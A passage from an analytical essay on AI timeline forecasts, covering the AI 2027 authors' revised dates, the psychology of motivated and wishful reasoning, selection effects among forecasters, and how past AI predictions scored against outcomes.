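In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported a further small move. They gave these dates for an Automated Coder:

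| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They had added two ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, thought the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and expected an Automated Coder when the uplift reached 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His full model gave an earlier date, partly because it allows for growth to accelerate.

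The forecast date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo used METR's trial to set a rough lower limit of 1.04, and starting from that figure would move the date to spring 2030. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which would move the date to September 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave about the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had estimated the inputs for all three methods himself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have unknowingly chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results first.

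They also clarified whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The group had implied that they did, but some authors had assumed there would be none. From August, all their forecasts were conditional on AI advancing as fast as was technically feasible. That condition is reasonable, but it makes the older forecasts harder to score if governments or companies intervene.

### November 2026

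Five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

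The authors calculated from METR's figures that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, since AI's 80% share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They estimated that this put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

A result that improbable is evidence against the model. Suppose the authors had been 80% confident in the model, and would have given a speed-up of this size a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Then METR's figure, taken at face value, should have lowered their confidence to about 35%. They said the model had been wrong and looked for the mistake, but reached no firm conclusion about what it was.

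In the meantime they estimated the date in several other ways:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution for each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
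| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method is the least convincing. Those runs were a small minority in which several uncertain quantities happened to favour rapid progress. Keeping only them makes sense if the model is roughly right, but if it is wrong in some basic way, they may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons and predict later progress poorly. The authors got later dates when they also required the runs to match their estimate for May.

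Most of the other methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they could share the same errors. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.24, which is a much weaker reason to bring the date forward. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the evidence that Anthropic removed. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that the report "is missing too much".

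People who accepted the report still disagreed about the date. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought they should have changed their views months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration all along. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that such forecasts rely too much on tidy test problems. Data from OpenAI's workplace suggested that the length of real tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on time horizons. It is a weaker reason to doubt the November forecast, which started from the pace of progress at Anthropic, though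 METR measured that pace with tidy problems too.

### How well does the record hold up?

Kokotajlo and Lifland attached probabilities to dates, named in advance some observations that would change their forecasts, and graded their own predictions, all of which people defending a faith seldom do. In 2025 they could have defended 2027 with the excuses that Tetlock collected, but they moved their dates later and published the errors in their model. They have now admitted to errors in both directions, since their first model predicted progress that was too fast and their second, if METR is right, predicted progress that was too slow.

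One of Kokotajlo's statements does fail the test of conservation of expected evidence. In December 2025 he wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines. He planned to revise his forecast within about three months and expected to move it to an earlier date, but he left his median unchanged. He should have moved it at once, unless a small chance of a large revision to a later date balanced the likely revision to an earlier one, and he didn't mention such a chance. In April 2026 he moved his forecast earlier by more than a year, although the reasons he published were mostly about public evidence.

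He has also revised his dates in long runs in the same direction. He moved them earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier three times since. If every revision had been equally likely to go either way, eleven revisions would change direction no more than twice only about 5% of the time. Such runs can mean that a forecaster moves too little each time and then has to move again. But a median forecast should move later as time passes without the event, which might explain some of the delays in 2025, though not the first four moves, which were to earlier dates.

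The AI 2027 group has changed its main milestone twice, from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder and then to a Superhuman AI Researcher. This did little harm, because the group kept publishing its history of AGI medians. The milestones' definitions are a bigger problem, because they depend on whether a company would rather lose its human staff or its AI, a choice no company is likely to face. At the end of 2027, people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher exists.

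The AI 2027 team also repeated the mistake that had misled the newspapers. The headline of its November post said the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 "after all", without giving a probability or mentioning a slowdown. The post then called for an industry-wide pause. People who want a pause have a reason to emphasise early dates, but people who honestly expect a dangerous explosion next year also have a reason to want a pause, so the call for one doesn't show that the forecast is biased. The team was already worried about AI in 2025, when it moved its dates later.

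The condition about a slowdown gives the authors only limited room to excuse a missed forecast. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published on 1 December, Lifland (2026) estimated how long different measures would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher. If companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, the median delay would be about two months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would add about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout, and its six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If no stronger measures are taken and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the authors can't reasonably blame the slowdown.

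A missed forecast would still not refute them. Suppose they mean 60% by "likely", and a sceptic gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 10% chance of arriving in 2027. Its failure to arrive would be 2.25 times as probable on the sceptic's view as on theirs, while its arrival would be six times as probable on their view as on the sceptic's.

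## How hopes, fears and interests distort estimates

Almost everyone who publishes a date for the Singularity stands to gain or lose something. Kokotajlo and Lifland want an industry-wide pause, Kurzweil hopes to live long enough to merge with machines, company leaders need investors, and critics have to defend what they said five years ago. These motives don't make anyone's estimate wrong. But psychologists have measured how much such motives affect judgement, and the dates of enough recent AI forecasts have passed that we can check their errors for bias.

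### How people reach conclusions they want

Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people can't simply believe whatever they like. Someone who wants a conclusion looks for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and often gives up the conclusion if she can't find one. Her search is biased because she remembers the facts and picks the rules that help her case. She doesn't notice that she has passed over others, so she feels objective. For example, students who want to believe they will succeed may recall more of their past successes than their failures, then invent a theory about why their personality suits them to study.

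The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the double standard as two questions in *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991). People ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and accept it on one decent argument, but they ask "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike and reject it over one flaw. METR's report on Anthropic contains true statements that suit either side. A believer in an intelligence explosion can stop reading at the finding that models were improving almost twice as fast as before, and a sceptic can stop at the admission that Anthropic removed much of the evidence.

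In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez found that people stopped checking sooner when they liked the result. The researchers invented an enzyme deficiency and asked students to test themselves for it by wetting a strip of paper with saliva. Some students believed that no change in colour meant they were ill, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed. Students who took this as bad news waited longer for a change and were more likely to repeat the test.

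Stopping early need not bias a person's estimate on average, provided she counts everything she has read. Suppose Vera is 50% confident that an intelligence explosion will happen and plans to read up to three reports. Each report has a two-thirds chance of being favourable if the explosion will happen and a one-third chance if it won't, so a favourable report doubles her odds and an unfavourable one halves them. She stops as soon as her confidence rises above 50%. She has a 61% chance of ending at 67%, a 22% chance of ending at 33% and a 17% chance of ending at 11%, which still averages to 50%.

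If Vera also finds an excuse to dismiss every unfavourable report, she ends at 67% unless all three are unfavourable, and her average rises to 64%. This double standard, rather than stopping early, shifts her average. Stopping early can still mislead a pollster. If a thousand people stop reading as Vera does but count every report fairly, about 610 of them will become more confident, even if the group as a whole has learned nothing from the reports.

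Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people who expected to have to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The warning worked only if it came before they saw the evidence, presumably because people warned afterwards had already decided what to notice. Trying to be accurate could even backfire, since people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details.

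Expertise does not reliably protect people from motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the law professor Dan Kahan said that expert scientists also sometimes reason towards exciting conclusions, and warned that we may notice this only in people who disagree with us.

### Does wanting something make it seem likelier?

Forecasts differ from most of the judgements Kunda discussed because they eventually turn out right or wrong. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) found only 17 reports of experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome but gave them no control over it.

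Most of the experiments used a design from 1951, in which children said whether they expected a picture card before drawing from a pack. When only a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Adults in a later version were much less biased, expecting the marked card 61% of the time when it would win them points and 48% of the time when it would lose them points.

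Wanting an outcome had these average effects:

| What people had to give | Setting | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no prediction | Games of chance | The odds of predicting it were 2.26 times as high |
| A probability or a level of confidence | Games of chance | Almost none (0.01 standard deviations) |
| A probability | Contests and other more realistic events | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

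An odds ratio of 2.26 is enough to raise the share of people who predict an event from 40% to 60%. Yet desire hardly affected the probabilities that people stated in the same kind of game. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* offers the explanation that people often judge the chances realistically but guess in the direction they want when a prediction feels arbitrary. If half the cards in a pack are marked, people have no good reason to predict either kind, so they may predict the kind they hope for.

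If this carries over to AI, hope and fear influence a prediction such as "it will happen in 2029" more than a probability such as "there is a 30% chance by 2029". A forecaster whose estimate spans many years has little reason to name 2029 over 2031, much as a player with an evenly mixed pack has little reason to guess one kind of card over another.

Nobody can calculate the odds of an intelligence explosion as they can for a draw from a deck of cards, so experiments with more realistic events are a better guide. There were only seven, and their results were mixed. In two, people on arbitrary teams watched a darts contest and rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In another, participants who would win a lottery ticket if the stock market moved by a certain amount were no more likely to expect the move, perhaps because the experimenters also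 offered $20 for accuracy. A study of an estimation contest found that a prize had no effect on participants' forecasts until they had seen the first round. After that, those who wanted the winner of that round to win overall gave more weight to the early result. This fits Kunda's theory, because participants needed some evidence before they could interpret it to suit their hopes, and people making forecasts about AI get new evidence every week.

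An effect of 0.20 standard deviations isn't large. If people's estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030 had a standard deviation of 20 points, desire would shift them by about four points. Krizan and Windschitl concluded that the evidence for the bias was "surprisingly thin". They also suggested that people restrain themselves when they know that events will expose their errors. That knowledge restrains someone who predicts a Singularity for 2045 less.

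Hopes and expectations are much more strongly correlated outside the laboratory. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, as did 73% of Hoover's supporters for their candidate. Hope may not have caused these expectations. What people knew about a candidate could have shaped both, or people could have come to support the candidate they thought would win. *Not by desire alone* suggests that people also like their predictions and preferences to agree. They could change either one to match the other, so someone who expects AI to transform the world may come to welcome it.

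The best evidence that the bias can last comes from a study of American football fans who predicted results through a whole season (Massey et al., 2011). According to the study's manuscript, *Hope Over Experience*, the fans were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks, even though they learned every week how their teams had done. In the manuscript, comparisons between fans of different teams also showed that desire was driving the bias. People who forecast the Singularity may wait decades for a result, so we can't count on experience to correct them.

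### The Maes–Garreau law

One testable version of the wishful-thinking charge is that people predict the technology they hope for will arrive just within their own lifetimes. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. He based it on Maes's observation in the 1990s that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds tended to expect the technology by about the time they would turn 70.

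The best-known advocates seem to predict dates near the end of their own lifetimes, but this is weak evidence of bias. Good, born in 1916, thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by the end of the twentieth century, when he would have been 84. Vinge, born in 1944, set his latest date at 2030, when he would have been 86. Kurzweil, born in 1948, predicts 2045, when he would be 97, and he works hard to stay healthy. Three matching examples are easy to find, and most adults who expect something within fifty years will also expect it at roughly the end of their lives.

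If the law were true, older people would give nearer dates. Someone aged 30 who expected to live to 80 would predict the Singularity in slightly under fifty years, and someone aged 60 in slightly under twenty. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. Where they could find a predictor's age, they compared the predicted date with that person's expected year of death. Under the law, most of the differences should have been close to zero, but they were spread widely and did not cluster there.

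Armstrong and Sotala instead found that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts and amateurs gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. A date twenty years away is convenient for predictors because it is close enough for people to care but far enough away that they won't have to answer for it soon. The data can't show that people chose it for this reason, though. The researchers had to rely on public statements, and someone who thinks AI is three centuries away has little reason to write about it.

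Later surveys also count against the law. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in December 2024. Researchers' life expectancies can't have fallen by 19 years between those surveys, so something else must have changed their estimates, most obviously the progress of AI. A particular believer may still have chosen a date because he wants to live to see it, but Armstrong and Sotala's result means that we shouldn't assume so.

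### "I hadn't been updating"

Yudkowsky has described how a commitment distorted his own judgement. As a teenager in 1996, he decided to devote his life to bringing about the Singularity as quickly as possible. He believed a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it, so he saw no need to design it to be good. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to build such a machine. Late in 2002 he concluded that a machine built on his plan could have killed everyone.

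Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, wrote of those six years, "I hadn't been updating", though he had noticed problems along the way. In another essay from the same month, he compared himself to an army retreating by inches, since he conceded one small point after another and each time found that he could carry on with the same plan. This is very close to what Kunda described, because Yudkowsky accepted evidence when he had to but didn't let it change the conclusion he had built his life around.

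Yudkowsky's commitment seems to have affected his view of whether superintelligence would be good more than his view of whether it would come. Buchak allows people to stay committed to a project as long as their credences follow the evidence. Yudkowsky's account shows how hard it can be to keep commitment from influencing credences, especially for someone who has told others to join him.

One reader of the essay asked him how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Another asked how far back he had gone in reconsidering his choices, and whether he had looked again at the alternatives to AI. He went from hoping for superintelligence to fearing it, but he kept believing that it was coming and that little else mattered as much. He may have been right to, since the danger of a machine is no evidence that nobody can build it. But a man who has given his career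 to a subject has a stake in its importance, whether he expects it to do good or harm.

### Money, urgency and reputation

A reader of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* objected in a comment that it began with the opinions of company leaders. The reader wrote that the heads of AI companies were "outrageously motivated" to give early dates because they were competing for investment, and that nobody listens very seriously to the heads of cryptocurrency companies about the future of cryptocurrency.

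AI executives' public statements about AGI are weak evidence, but they aren't worthless. Suppose that a chief executive who privately thinks AGI is likely by 2030 has a 90% chance of saying so in public, and that one who doesn't think so has a 60% chance of saying it anyway. If we start out 50% confident that he believes it, hearing him say it should raise our confidence only to 60%. Hearing him say that AGI will take much longer should lower it to 20%, because he would rarely say that unless he meant it. We would still have to judge how strongly his belief counts as evidence about AI, since he may have persuaded himself as well as his investors.

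An executive's interests can also lead him to play down AI. If he wants to avoid regulation, he would rather describe it as ordinary software, and if he sells to hospitals, he would rather it sounded dependable than revolutionary.

As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four of them as failures. Three of the failures came from company leaders: Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code. The fourth came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who wasn't selling radiology software but expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Five predictions is a very small sample, though, and the website selects prominent ones, which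 are likely to be the boldest.

Amodei's prediction was also less wrong than it sounds, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code by June 2026. His date was too early, and his claim was too broad if he meant all programmers everywhere, but he was closer than someone who thought the idea ridiculous.

When forecasts differ, it is often hard to tell whether the forecasters have different interests or different knowledge. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Klement (2026) described a survey in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public estimated how AI would affect economic growth. Even if AI advanced rapidly, only the AI industry's insiders expected growth to exceed 4% a year. Klement suspected that this was partly "talking your own book", the investors' term for praising assets they already own. He could be right, but the insiders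 may also know more about AI and less about economies than the economists, who have spent their careers studying countries that don't grow at that rate.

Campaigners have an interest in urgency because an appeal that begins "this will probably happen next year" raises more money than one that begins "this might happen in the next twenty years". But a campaigner who names a near date and gets it wrong becomes much easier to ignore, so a careful one has reason to leave the date vague. In that case, claims too vague to be proven wrong are a bigger concern than exaggerated dates.

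Critics have a stake in their earlier dismissals. Someone who has told readers for ten years that AI is mostly hype can avoid admitting a mistake by finding a flaw in each new result, and there is always one to find. He may also have newsletter subscribers who pay to read about flaws. As with the chief executive, we learn very little when he repeats his usual view and much more when he says he was wrong.

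### Fear

Fear can distort an estimate in either direction. A frightened person may refuse to think about a danger and so underestimate it, or may think of little else and overestimate it. Krizan and Windschitl also mention that people may keep their expectations low to avoid disappointment. In about half of the games of chance where people gave probabilities or levels of confidence, they were slightly less optimistic about the outcomes they wanted. In one of the psychologists' own experiments, participants who would earn more if a teammate won a quiz were too optimistic about the easy topics and too pessimistic about the hard ones.

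Some people may also deliberately overstate a danger in the hope that others will prevent it. Listeners who take such an estimate at face value will be misled, even though the exaggeration isn't a bias in what the speaker believes.

Many of the people who expect AI soonest are now afraid of it, which suggests that wishful thinking isn't the main reason for early dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey with 421 participants. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. Kurzweil, who expects something close to paradise, gives a later date for the Singularity.

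Portfolio reports that between AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys, researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control rose from 5% to 10%. Their median date for machines that outperform people at everything moved from 2047 to 2042. Fear may have led researchers to give earlier dates, or expecting the machines sooner may have made them more afraid. The simplest explanation is that the same new AI systems caused both changes, just as knowledge of a candidate can shape both voters' hopes and their expectations.

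Hopeful and fearful believers may also share a wish to live at the most important moment in history. That wish would make both groups expect the Singularity soon, so comparing their estimates can't reveal its effect. Sceptics can have a similar wish to be the only people thinking sensibly.

### Who joins the field, and whom they listen to

A group's estimates can be badly skewed even if nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose a thousand people read the arguments about AI, and a hundred of them conclude that it will transform the world within ten years. Half of those hundred go to work on the subject because it seems urgent to them, but only 5% of the other nine hundred do. The field then has 50 people who expect a transformation within ten years and 45 who don't. A survey of the field would find that most of its members expect one, although 90% of the people who read the arguments disagreed.

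Audiences can select themselves in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion at Harvard put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50% before it began. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. Some of the gap may be due to the slightly different Harvard question, which referred to "unimpeded" development, and to advances in AI over the two years between. But people who think the danger is remote are also less likely to attend such a discussion.

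*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Knowing little about the subject may make experts complacent, but it is just as possible that experts who aren't worried have little reason to study it. People who want more concern about AI tend to treat the finding as proof of the first explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to teach the material to randomly chosen experts and see whether their estimates changed.

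Selection affects surveys of ordinary AI researchers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many people who are optimistic about the field, because pessimists went into other fields. The December 2024 survey probably also had the opposite bias. It invited people who had published at leading conferences and in a leading journal, where the most advanced companies now publish less, so it probably missed many of the people with the best view of recent progress. Only about 10% of those invited replied.

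The wording of the question affected estimates far more than any plausible bias. The median answer was 2042 when AI Impacts asked for the year machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 when it asked for the year they would be able to do every occupation. The 56-year gap between two similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate that hope or fear could distort.

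People who have joined a field also copy one another's dates, often for good reason, because a colleague may know something they don't. The trouble is that copied estimates look like independent confirmation. If the errors of n forecasters are equally large, and any two have a correlation of r, then averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Twenty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two. So a room full of people who all say 2030 may contain little more information than a conversation with two strangers.

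Lifland's record shows both problems. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, in 2021, when his median for AGI was 2060, he was applying a rule of thumb that people interested in AI and AI safety are biased or selected towards early dates. The rule was sensible, since some selection was almost certainly going on, but it didn't specify how many years to add. In July 2022 he admitted that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" AI's progress on two tests, and he brought his median forward by ten years.

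His 2060 forecast for AGI can't be marked wrong yet, because AGI hasn't arrived, but he underestimated how fast AI would progress along the way. A group's bias is a reason to give less weight to its opinion. It isn't evidence that AI will progress slowly, and it doesn't change the result of a test.

In mid-2024 he brought his median forward again, by three years, at least partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He was right to move if they showed him evidence he hadn't seen. But if they had mostly got their dates from one another, he was counting one opinion several times, from a group he had once thought too biased to trust. He no longer remembers exactly why he changed his mind, so no one can tell which happened.

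### Marking one's own predictions

Kurzweil has graded more of his own predictions than any other advocate of the Singularity. In 1999 he published forecasts for 2009. In 2010 he marked 147 of them and judged 127, or 86%, to be correct or essentially correct. He counted only three as entirely wrong.

Armstrong later divided the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to assess them. They judged only about 40% true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

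Getting 40% of such statements right ten years ahead is quite respectable, but it is less than half of what Kurzweil awarded himself. He may still have graded himself honestly. Many of the forecasts described a technology as common or routine without saying how common, so a sympathetic grader could count them as correct and a hostile one could fail them. Kurzweil also attached no probabilities, so even an agreed score wouldn't show whether he had been overconfident. A high score can also come from easy predictions, such as that people will still use telephones.

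The forecasts for 2019 mostly failed because the technology was late or people hadn't taken it up. We would expect this error from a hopeful forecaster, but also from one who extrapolates computing power and forgets how slowly people change their habits.

Todd marked his own forecasts harshly, but that doesn't show he was impartial. Of the rough numbers he had published in March 2025, he judged about three to be on track and three or four to be too slow. He had argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and admitting that he underestimated AI makes that argument look stronger. Admitting that his forecasts had been too fast would have been harder. The outcomes he cites are public, though, so readers can check his marking for themselves.

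### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Much of Todd's comparison relies on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, it regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public for numerical forecasts about AI. Here are some of the results, with two from other sources:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026 | LEAP's median expert said 14%; Todd said 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
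| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most said 3 hours; Todd said 6 | AI reached 3 hours in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters said $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | The median researcher in December 2024 said about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
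| Large effects on national output and employment by now | Most expected none | None |

The median expert expected AI to reach 33% on the programming test at the end of 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the experts disagreed widely about how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the probability at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. The year after they answered, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the problems. A single "expert view" would have hidden the experts who had thought a solution likely.

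Company leaders expected the most progress, followed by AI experts, then superforecasters and the public. This is roughly the order of how much each group stands to gain from AI, as a theory of self-interest would predict. But by Todd's scoring, actual progress fell between what the leaders and the experts expected, and much closer to the leaders' forecasts. Superforecasters, who had the least to gain and the best general forecasting records, underestimated progress by more than the experts did.

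Having no stake in AI didn't make people accurate about it. The superforecasters' most likely mistake was to assume that things would change slowly, an assumption that had served them well elsewhere. Todd made a milder version of this mistake when he half expected progress to fall back to its pre-2024 pace.

In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters and specialists made predictions about several threats to humanity. *Assessing near-term accuracy* scored 38 of the questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they can't have been underestimating technology in general. Wishful thinking might explain the optimism about climate, but it could also explain the caution about AI only if most of the forecasters had been dreading AI's success.

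One of the tournament's questions that is still open is whether Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.

These results don't show that people always underestimate AI. The forecasts in Todd's comparison cover only about 18 months, and one unexpected development, such as the success of models that reason before they answer, could have made nearly all of them too low. That shared cause would make their errors weaker evidence of a general tendency. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones and judged their sense of the overall pace "just right". An older analysis from Open Philanthropy found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated AI's benchmark scores but overestimated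 the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

### Believers and sceptics with equal scores

The survey of 421 forecasters allows the most direct check on whether belief in an early transformation distorts other predictions. Its participants forecast, around the beginning of 2025, where AI would stand at the end of that year:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
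| RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

As a group, these forecasters expected AI to transform the world soon, and many of them were frightened by it. Their forecasts were very close on two of the four tests shown here, too high on one and much too low on the other. They predicted only about half the revenue the companies earned. If their expectations and fears had made them exaggerate, most of their forecasts should have been too high. Their clearest overestimate was of how worried other people would become, an easy mistake for people who are worried themselves and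 mostly talk to others who are.

Epoch AI then divided the group by timeline. Those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the AI tests, and those who expected this later averaged 0.059 (higher is better). The difference was tiny on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2, and chance alone would produce one at least as large 39% of the time.

This result is reassuring about bias, since hopes and fears evidently didn't distort the believers' near-term forecasts. But recent accuracy can't settle who is right about an explosion, because the two groups were almost equally accurate despite disagreeing by years or decades about when AI would transform the world. For example, much of the disagreement between Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, is about what high benchmark scores mean for the world, so they could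 forecast the same scores and still disagree.

Ines, for example, starts by giving a 20% chance that AI progress is about to stall, a 50% chance that it will stay fast without setting off an explosion, and a 30% chance that an explosion is coming. She would expect results as good as those of 2025 and 2026 with a probability of 5% if progress were stalling, 50% if it were steady and 60% if an explosion were on its way:

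| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is about to stall | 20% | 2% |
| Fast progress without an explosion | 50% | 57% |
| An explosion is coming | 30% | 41% |

The results nearly eliminate the first view and are hard to reconcile with claims in early 2025 that AI had hit a wall. But they barely distinguish between the other two views, and Ines's credence in an explosion rose mostly because a stall now looks much less likely.

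They do differ in their forecasts of how much AI speeds up AI research and whether that speed-up keeps growing. Even the forecasters with the best recent records have predicted this badly. *AI 2027* came closer than most forecasts on revenue and other measures of progress, but its forecasters first overestimated AI's contribution to research and then, if METR's figures are right, underestimated it.

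## Ways to keep a forecast answerable to evidence

Whatever their motives, believers and sceptics can do several things to make their own mistakes easier to see and harder to explain away.

### Turning a slogan into a test

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast is hard to check, because an AI could beat laureates in an exam and still be unable to run a research project.

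Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In late 2025 he tried to operationalise the prediction, which means restating it so that anyone can later check whether it came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* inferred that powerful AI should be able to do:

- all or nearly all AI research, at least as fast as people would
- all or nearly all the scientific work that people at a given company or laboratory can do remotely, in most relevant fields
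- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

If AI plainly can't do these things by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will consider the prediction false.

Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. It wrote "we expect" in one statement, but in another it said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" those dates. He assumed Anthropic's probability was about 50% and put his own at 6%.

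Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to prepare if Anthropic was right, so Greenblatt worked out what should happen earlier. He took the story in *AI 2027*, compressed it to about 60% of its length, and arrived at these milestones for work inside an AI company:

| Date | How much faster research engineers work with AI | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
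| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | All or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Anthropic hadn't endorsed this timetable. Greenblatt built it because the company had published almost no intermediate predictions of its own.

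He expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly like March 2026 in the table. This was mainly because METR's time-horizon trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the test tasks that take people 16 hours, far short of automating research engineering.

Greenblatt also said beforehand how the results would change his forecast. If the June milestone was met, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%. If progress matched his own forecast, he would move his dates slightly later. If it fell between the two forecasts, he would expect powerful AI sooner, and he thought Anthropic should expect it later.

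### How the milestones have fared

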